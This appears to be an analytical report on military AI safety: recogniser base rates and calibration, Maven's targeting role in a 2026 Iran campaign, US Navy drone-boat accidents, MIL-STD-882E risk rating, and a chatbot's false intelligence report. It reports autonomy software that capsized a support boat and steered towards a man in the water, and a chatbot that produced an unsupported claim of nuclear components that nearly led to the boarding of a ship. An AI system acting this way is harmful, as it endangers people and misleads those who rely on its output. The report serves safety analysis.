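Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A recogniser detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is therefore

90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

Yet the software labelled 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its makers could advertise 95 per cent accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

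The result depends on the base rate, the share of launchers among the vehicles. In a military depot where half the vehicles are launchers, about 95 per cent of the same software's alarms would be correct. A test set with as many launchers as trucks will therefore make the software's alarms look far more reliable than they will be on an ordinary road.

A second check can help a great deal, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second check is assumed to be as good as the first and is applied only to the flagged vehicles. In the third row, half of the 495 false alarms come from lookalikes that both checks get wrong, and the second check rules out 95 per cent of the rest.

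| Checks | Launchers still flagged | Other vehicles still flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Second check, independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Second check, half of false alarms shared | 81 | 260 | 24% |
| Second check, identical errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even when its errors are independent of the first check's, the second check loses nine launchers, and about one flag in four is still false. It achieves nothing if the errors are identical, however many people or programs perform it. An analyst who sees the software's label before looking at the image will tend to share its errors, as will a monitor trained on the same data. A radar track, a recent photograph from another angle or a report from someone on the ground is more likely to expose a mistake, because it does not depend on the same evidence.

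### Limiting and checking a learned recogniser

The starting point is a written domain of use, which for an image recogniser should list the sensors, the range of viewing angles, the smallest usable object size in pixels, the terrain, season and weather, and the objects the software can name. Engineers can turn part of this list into automatic checks, since a drone's equipment can record the camera's angle and position. A check that blocked overhead images would have stopped the Air Force's recogniser before it labelled anything.

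An Air Force official named Cropsey argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that another advantage of narrow uses is that operators have a fair intuition of what the results should look like. But no document can list every condition, and the camera's records will not show that the enemy has built a new kind of decoy.

Test data should cover combinations of conditions in the domain, because software that works in snow and at steep angles may still fail on a steep view of a snowy field. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three viewing angles and four sensors make 240 combinations, so a hundred labelled images of each would require 24,000 images. Testers should report the worst combinations as well as the average. If any image of a site is in the training set, they should keep all images of that site out of the test set, or the software may score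 well by recognising the site. They should also keep some test images sealed until the end to guard against the repeated tuning that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

Where real images are missing, researchers generate synthetic ones from those they have. Synthetic images can show angles and weather that no camera recorded, but a generator that renders snow inaccurately will produce bad training data and a misleading test.

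To measure calibration, testers group the software's outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that were right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. If all the outputs in the Air Force trial belonged to one group, the error was |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, where zero would be perfect. A standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax. With a constant of 2, the "launcher, 94%" in the earlier example becomes "launcher, 74%". This doesn't change the label, so it can't correct a wrong one. A constant fitted to summer images also may not suit winter ones.

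An average can also hide bad calibration. Software might report 90 per cent confidence for every image but be right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and only 25 per cent in snow. If 12 per cent of the test images show snow and the rest show clear weather, its overall accuracy is about 90 per cent and its calibration looks perfect. A commander using it in snow would see a confidence figure 65 points too high.

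Other methods check for unfamiliar inputs and can be used when the right answer isn't available. One compares the patterns that the network extracts from a new image with those from its training images, and raises an alert if they differ too much. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Both need a threshold, and making it strict enough to catch most strange images means rejecting many usable ones. Engineers can set the threshold only by testing unfamiliar images they have thought of, while an enemy looks for others. Good decoys are especially hard to detect this way because they resemble the training images.

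When its confidence is low or the input is unusual, the software can abstain, giving no label and passing the image to a person. Engineers weigh the error rate among the images it still labels against the number it leaves to people. If it abstains on a fifth of 10,000 images, people have to examine 2,000. Abstention also depends on the other safeguards. A rule to abstain below 80 per cent confidence would not have caught the errors that the Air Force recogniser made with 90 per cent confidence.

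After delivery, engineers need to watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the software's accuracy. They can compare the brightness of incoming images, the spread of confidence scores and the share of flagged vehicles with the values from testing. In the base-rate example, the software flags about 6 per cent of vehicles. If that rose to 15 per cent in December, the cause might be snow or additional enemy launchers. To find out, people have to check a random sample of labels, including those for vehicles that the software dismissed. With 100 checked labels and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, chance alone typically moves the result by about three percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03). A sample of that size would usually reveal a fall to 80 per cent, but not one to 88 per cent.

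All of this requires ground truth, meaning verified knowledge of what each object was, which is scarce in war. The Air Force cannot photograph more Chinese or Russian missiles the way a driverless-car company can send out vehicles to photograph more pedestrians. Defense One noted that the Air Force's archives may hold plenty of overhead imagery but little from other angles. After a strike, the enemy usually controls the site, the explosion may have destroyed the evidence, and the attacker may assess the damage with the same sensors that picked the target. A launcher that the software missed may go unrecorded until it fires. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon also often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors do not secure the rights.

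### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

When the United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven did much more than label objects in video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a description by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed routes and munitions. Since late 2024 Maven had included Anthropic's large language model, Claude, which helped to produce and rank target lists. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, and other companies took over its role.

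US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data and said it helped leaders decide faster. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The military says commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the steps before that decision now go so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check them. One officer she interviewed for her book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

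Maven's 2024 accuracy figure of 60 per cent measured how well the software identified objects, but many targets in Iran were fixed installations that planners could take from existing intelligence records. The figure therefore does not imply that 40 per cent of the targets in Iran were wrong. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well against targets without camouflage, and Livingstone suggests that Iran's bases may fit that description. For fixed sites, an outdated record is a greater danger than misidentification by the software.

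### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

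The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the record into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

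There is no public evidence that AI software misidentified the school in an image, and no published official finding that AI played a role in the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times did include AI among the causes, saying that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

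The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians, none of which reviewed the site. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the elections of 3 November. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), summarising reporting by The Atlantic, said the Pentagon had still not publicly named a cause later that month.

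If the officials' account is right, the mistake was in the record, and any reviewer who relied on that record would have repeated it, as in the last row of the table above. Better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had applied it to a recent picture of the site. The staff also counted on Maven to make a check that, according to the officials, nobody had established it would make. A written domain of use should therefore state which checks the software does not make and whether it tests the age of its data.

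A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simpler idea, automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. This might well have worked at Minab, where the school had its own website, but it would miss a school that isn't on any map. Staff who assume that the new function catches everything would again be trusting the software too much.

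### Whether better recognition would reduce mistakes

Supporters of Maven argue that better software would save lives. Kraus reports that after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team claimed the victims would have lived if AI had reached drone cameras sooner. The strike had not involved Maven. Another team member told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a 2011 friendly-fire incident, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

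The 2024 comparison shows that it can be. But the argument has merit where the software warns people of civilians instead of proposing targets. The software does not tire, it can examine every frame, and it did find the person in the bushes. Suppose, using Maven's figures for illustration, that an analyst overlooks a civilian in 16 scenes out of 100 and the software in 40. If their errors are independent and either can halt a strike, both will overlook the civilian in about 6 scenes out of 100 (0.16 × 0.40). A false alarm then delays the strike, and sometimes means the target is missed, but it does not kill a bystander. Even poor software could help in this role, although labelling a car correctly does not reveal who is driving it or why.

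Faster targeting may cancel the benefit of more accurate recognition. If the software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong people but commanders order four times as many strikes, the number of such mistakes doubles. Kraus considers the net effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear, and there is too little data to determine it. A useful trial would have analysts judge the same scenes with and without the software, in both snow and sunshine, and would count mistaken decisions to strike as well as mistaken labels.

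## The US Navy's drone boats in 2025: collisions, stalled boats and the problem of stopping safely

Unlike a wrong label from Maven, a mistake by software that steers a vehicle can do harm without anyone acting on it. Between May and July 2025, small uncrewed boats went wrong in three US Navy trials. In one, an engine started when it should have stayed off. In the other two, boats stopped where other vessels could hit them.

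The drone boats that Ukraine sends against Russian ships are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars apiece. Much of the money for them came through Replicator, a $1 billion programme that the Pentagon launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of drones and the software to control them.

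### What happened, and who says so

The Navy has confirmed more about the June accident than about the other incidents. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a statement from NAVWAR, the Navy command for information warfare systems. At about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The vessel "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention, and the trial halted for a safety stand-down. NAVWAR did not answer when asked whether the command came from a human or a technical malfunction, and declined to confirm the type of vessel.

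In a passage from her book on Maven, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), Katrina Manson identifies the vessel as a GARC, a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies. It was running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral, and a safety lock was supposed to keep the software from taking control until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that removed the lock.

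The software had a rule to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which a boat on a towline cannot do. The GARC sped off, slowed, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Then, for reasons still unclear, the GARC turned and drove towards the captain in the water. A second towboat captain steered between them while a third pulled the man out, about three minutes after the trouble began. L3Harris has confirmed part of this on the record. Its spokesperson said the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company, which implies that a person caused it.

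The July collision happened during a trial meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a motionless grey boat and a black one approaching it at high speed. BlackSea built one boat and its rival Saronic built the other.

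The cause is much less certain. In the full Reuters report, which TRT World carried, one unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both the June and July accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two other unnamed people said the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million. The pause doesn't prove L3Harris was at fault, and Reuters does not establish whose software was steering either boat in July. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

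The May exercise became public last. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) describes a Navy attempt to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Military personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The failure may not have affected all 30 boats, since The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* and Sherwood News both cite the Journal article for a figure of more than a dozen.

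The Journal also saw a routine follow-up report in which four sailors complained of safety violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

More than a dozen boats went idle in one exercise, almost certainly because of a common-cause failure. If each boat had an independent 5 per cent chance of stalling, the chance of 13 or more out of 30 stalling would be less than one in a billion. The most likely explanation is a shared software version or setting, and the sailors' complaint about the configuration supports this.

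### Anduril's reply

Anduril responded to the press reports in a blog post, writing "We do fail … a lot", The Daily Upside reported. On the most favourable reading, a company tests to find out what breaks and learns little from a trial without failures.

This has considerable merit. Patriot's clock error survived until 1991 because nobody had run the system long enough to expose it. According to Manson, the programme responded to the June accident by adding a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and making them display their operating mode prominently, and rival companies were to begin sharing safety lessons. The US Army was equally relaxed about Anduril's Ghost X reconnaissance drone after one failed during an exercise in Germany. Reuters quoted an Army spokesman as saying that hard landings and system failures can occur when units experiment with new technology. Anduril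 blamed a rotor and said the problem was fixed.

The sailors, however, objected to safety violations and to what the company had told them, not to the boats failing. A test that is supposed to produce failures needs towboats, clear water and a plan for recovering the whole fleet. An overnight scramble suggests that the planners had prepared for fewer failures. The people in support craft are also as vulnerable to drowning as any other crew.

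The US Coast Guard drew a similar lesson from a separate accident, described in Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*. Coast Guard investigators recommended that owners and operators consider setting a minimum number of observers. They also stressed training and following procedures, especially in tests that require crews to reduce a vessel's safety features.

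The case for tolerating test failures will also apply to fewer boats as they leave the test range. Davidson (2026), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*, reports that a commander took charge of a Navy unit for such vessels in May 2026 at Port Hueneme, a mile from the scene of the June 2025 accident.

### One company's software on another company's boat

A GARC has its own controller, which operates the engine and the rudder. The autonomy software comes from a different company and sends the controller commands for where to go and how fast. The interface between them can be dangerous even when both products work as specified.

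Suppose the boatbuilder specifies that the controller keeps the last valid speed command until a new one arrives, so that a short interruption does not stop the boat. The software company specifies that its program stops sending commands when it detects a fault, because its engineers assume that a boat without commands will stop. Each product passes its own company's tests, which check it only against that company's specification. But if the software detects a fault at 30 knots, the boat continues at that speed with nothing steering it.

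The opposite mismatch can stall a fleet. Suppose a controller is set, as a precaution, to reject any message in an unfamiliar format and idle the engine, and a software company then changes its message format to correct an error. Both choices are reasonable, but if the boats receive the new software and keep the old controller settings, they all stop. Something like this may have happened in May, but the public accounts do not include the reason the boats rejected their inputs.

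The dangerous instruction in June was a safety rule to keep 80 metres away from everything. This rule prevents collisions in open water, but when the boat was on a towline, it made the software try to move away from an object that followed the boat wherever it went. A separate "under tow" mode, in which the controller ignores every engine command, would have removed the conflict. Engineers developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of looking for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, to find such hazards.

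L3Harris promotes its software as able to control uncrewed craft from different manufacturers, which is useful to a navy that doesn't want to depend on one supplier. But three autonomy programs and five types of boat make 15 pairings, and a new version of the software or the boat can bring back a hazard that engineers had already removed. Neither the software company nor the boatbuilder can analyse a pairing alone, because neither has the other's design. The government bought the boats and the software from different companies, so it is the obvious one to take responsibility for the combination.

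### Rating the boats under MIL-STD-882E

*MIL-STD-882E*, first issued in 2012, is still the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) lists a change of September 2023 as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites revision E. A working group has been preparing an update since 2021. A 2024 Pentagon briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard and outlined a revision F, with a revision G to follow.

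Engineers first rate the severity of a possible mishap. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that makes someone miss a working day, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible. The rating depends on what could happen. The captain in June declined medical attention, but the hazard is catastrophic because he could have drowned.

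They then estimate the probability of the mishap and read the risk level from a matrix. The percentages below are the standard's examples for the life of one item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
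| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose crews tow each boat 100 times in its life, an engine starts by mistake once in 2,000 tows, and one such start in 20 kills somebody. The probability of a death over one boat's life is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per cent. That counts as "occasional", and the risk is High. If a physical button makes mistaken starts a hundred times rarer, the probability falls to 0.0025 per cent, which counts as "remote", and the risk is still Serious. The standard also has an "eliminated" level for hazards that can no longer occur. To reach it, a crew might have to tow the boat with its engine physically unable to run.

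The July collision looks milder because both boats were uncrewed. The mishap was critical if the damage came to more than $1 million, and probably marginal if it came to less. The same collision would have been catastrophic if the drifting boat had carried a crew.

The weak point in this calculation is the invented figure of one mistaken start in 2,000. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but a software error causes the same failure every time the right conditions occur, and nobody knows how often they will. According to the armed services' software safety handbook, quoted in a conference presentation published by NDIA, engineers must assume that software will fail, with a probability of one, unless analysis supports a lower figure.

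*MIL-STD-882E* therefore has engineers assign software a control category instead of a probability, based on how much authority the software has and whether anything else can intervene. They combine the category with the severity to get a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
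| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware, but independent mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands, but something else must complete them or can back them up | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: supplies safety information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. A simple timer would be in category 1 if it started a dangerous machine that nobody could stop. In June, the GARC's software was also in category 1, because it controlled the engine and the captain could not take over.

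The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the amount of safety work engineers must do on the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they no longer have to analyse the code, and at index 3, they don't have to analyse the design either. At index 4, they only have to do safety-specific testing. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives the armed services more detailed guidance on these tasks.

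A stop button on the towboat would move the boats' software from category 1 to category 2, but the index would remain 1 because a death is possible. A lock that only a person on the spot can release might justify category 3 and index 2. Analysing the code will reveal less about any machine-learned parts of the software than about the rest, and the public accounts do not show how much of the software was machine-learned.

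If a programme skips the work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Under Pentagon instructions, it can still go ahead if the service's senior acquisition official accepts that risk. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, and the official above the manager can accept a Serious one.

The standard also requires engineers to look for hazards in system interfaces, including those with people, according to a presentation published by NDIA. Revision E added an analysis for systems of systems, which suits a boat that takes orders from another company's software. But when a contract names no specific task, only two sections of the standard are mandatory (EverySpec, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, 2012), and this analysis is in neither. If neither contract named it, each company could comply with the standard without analyzing the boat and software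 together.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its mode of operation and environment, so no state is safe everywhere. The guide gives the example of an armed weapon, which is safe "except to the enemy" during an attack but unsafe in storage.

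Stopping was the hazard in both May and July, even though a boat floats when its engine stops, while an aircraft falls. Designers have to decide in advance what a boat will do when it loses its link to the operator, and each of the usual choices can cause harm.

| Response to a lost link | Where it works | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the engine and drift | Open water with nobody near | A boat behind hits it, or the current carries it into a shipping lane |
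| Hold position under power | Calm water away from swimmers | The propeller turns near rescuers, and the boat needs working navigation |
| Continue on the last course | Short interruptions at sea | It hits whatever lies ahead |
| Return to a set point | Long missions, or under jamming | It crosses traffic, meets other returning boats or leads an enemy to the base |

The safest response to a fault depends on the boat's mode. A boat under tow should keep its engine off. A boat in formation should slow down, turn out of line and warn the others before it stops. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so a boat following 100 metres behind has six or seven seconds to avoid one that stops abruptly. The warning should come from a separate transmitter or light, because the software that normally sends it may have failed.

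Designers must also decide how long a boat should go without a message before it treats the link as lost. Suppose the operator's station sends one message a second and a tenth of them are lost at random. If the boat reacts after three missed messages, it will raise about three false alarms an hour (3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 3.2). If it waits for six, it will raise one in about 300 hours, but it will travel a further 46 metres before reacting. Even then, a fleet of 30 boats would have a false alarm about every ten hours. In practice, radio losses come in bursts, when a wave or a headland blocks the signal, so the true rate would be higher.

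The guide recommends an abort function that puts the system into a safe state. It also recommends that operators be able to take control or abort the mission where appropriate and feasible. A stop command must bypass the autonomy software to work when that software is faulty, so it needs its own receiver and power supply and a direct means of cutting the engine.

A fail-safe stop lets the engine run only while the boat keeps receiving a signal, so a flat battery or a broken wire also stops the boat. But an enemy could then stop the whole fleet by jamming the signal. A boat that stops only when it receives a stop message would keep running if jammed. The fail-safe stop is clearly better for trials with people nearby, and the Navy could disable it for combat.

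The command also has to come from someone authorised to send it. The guide says that an unmanned system should obey valid commands only from its "control entity", the person or software authorised to control it. This keeps an enemy from taking control, but it would have done little to help the towboat captain in June, who had the most urgent reason to stop the boat and no way to do it. Many motorboats have a cord that cuts the engine if the driver falls overboard. A transmitter on the captain's life jacket, authorised only to stop the boat he was towing, would have done a similar job.

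The guide also recommends that operators treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state. Stopping alone does not make a boat safe, because its engine may restart while someone is alongside.

The guide also proposes "deterministic checkpoints", at which a person or a simple, predictable program reviews what the autonomous software is about to do and can intervene. One form is runtime assurance, in which an independent monitor switches control to a verified backup. An even simpler checkpoint could have kept the GARC's software locked while the boat was inside the harbour, so the message from the dock would have had no effect.

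The guide sets out best practice, and none of it is compulsory. Programmes are expected to document any departure from it, and the relevant official is responsible for approving the added risk.

### Is AI getting in under weaker thresholds?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI is escaping the limits that society has placed on other dangerous technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They take their model for risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act, from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risks and society's representatives should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a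 year per million people.

AI has no such agreed limit. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have used their own judgement instead, and justify faster adoption by pointing to a race with China. They benefit from a change in what safety terms mean. To a safety engineer, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AI laboratories can use the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, without a numerical limit or a specified use. Officials who recognise the terms may then approve a system that has not passed the checks they normally imply.

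The two researchers also object to general benchmarks. Aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft against specific requirements, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can select targets.

Engineers set numerical thresholds for protective functions using safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At level 4, the range is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. If 30 boats must all stop at once and each stop command has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one boat keeps going is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). If each command has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing, the chance is 0.3 per cent. A commander who knows only that the stop command "worked in testing" cannot tell which of these risks applies.

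The paper is mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and nothing public suggests that one was steering the boats. The Navy's experience with them supports only part of the paper's argument. There was pressure to hurry, since Replicator was due to deliver its drones by August 2025. But the Navy responded to the June accident in a traditional way, with a stand-down, an investigation and a physical safeguard.

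The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that the main US standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, does not contain the threshold they want to defend. It ranks risks and requires a suitably senior official to accept them, but it forbids very little. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, notes that *MIL-STD-882E* barely defines how to mitigate a risk of a given level. A boat with a High risk can go to sea if the appropriate official signs off on it, and in wartime that may be the right decision. To show that a programme has fallen below the standard, a critic needs evidence that it skipped the analysis, underrated the risk or never obtained the signature.

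Defenders of faster adoption can also argue that caution puts people at risk, because a drone boat that fails may still be safer than sending a crew into the same waters. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The May exercise supports their view, since human crews would have been very unlikely to stop a dozen boats for the same reason in one exercise. But a commander choosing between a crewed boat and an uncrewed one has to compare them, and the comparison should include failures that stop many boats at once as well as average performance.

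Their complaint about who decides still holds despite the reply. A standard that relies on signatures works only if the person signing has an honest account of the risk, and four sailors wrote in May that a contractor had misguided the military. Public accounts of the June accident do not give the towing operation's risk rating or identify who accepted the risk.

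## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, a chatbot's error brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. The chatbot only produced text, unlike the software on the Navy's drone boats, which could start an engine. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Other outlets have mostly repeated CNN's reporting, so the number of articles is not independent confirmation.

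### What happened

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to the Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

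Commanders took the report seriously and began preparing to intercept the ship. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that two of the four sources described armed personnel getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called it off.

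One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously predicts a serious diplomatic incident, with a wider conflict possible in the wrong circumstances.

Much remains unknown. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item or invented one. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, and whether it was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the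 people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew of the error. (Its headline refers to "nuclear arms", but the false claim concerned components.)

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Intelligence agencies have had other such cases since these tools spread through the government, according to one source in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of CNN's story. Some senior officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust it. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count. But even rare errors add up at the scale on which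 the Pentagon now uses AI. Within five months, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its own AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false report that nobody caught, 30 million prompts would lead to 30 such reports.

### Why language models make unsupported statements

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

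P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this formula refers to the ship. Developers train models further to make true answers more probable, but a basic model has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the facts. Engineers call a fluent but unsupported statement a hallucination.

The wording of a question can help to produce a false report. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both food packaging and uranium enrichment. If the prompt mentions Iran and weapons, the chatbot is more likely to continue with the nuclear explanation, even though the prompt contains no new evidence about the pumps.

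Training can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, a model scores better on average by answering "I don't know" when its chance of being right is below 90 per cent. An error that could put an armed team on a foreign ship should carry a far larger penalty.

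Many chatbots now search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. This gives the model real evidence, but its answer can still be wrong. The search may return a document about another ship with a similar name. The model may also combine two true passages into a false conclusion. For example, someone on an intercepted call might mention a supplier of nuclear equipment, and a public record might show that the ship visited the supplier's home port. Neither passage shows that the supplier's goods are on board. CNN described public and secret information being combined, which is consistent with this kind of error but does not prove it.

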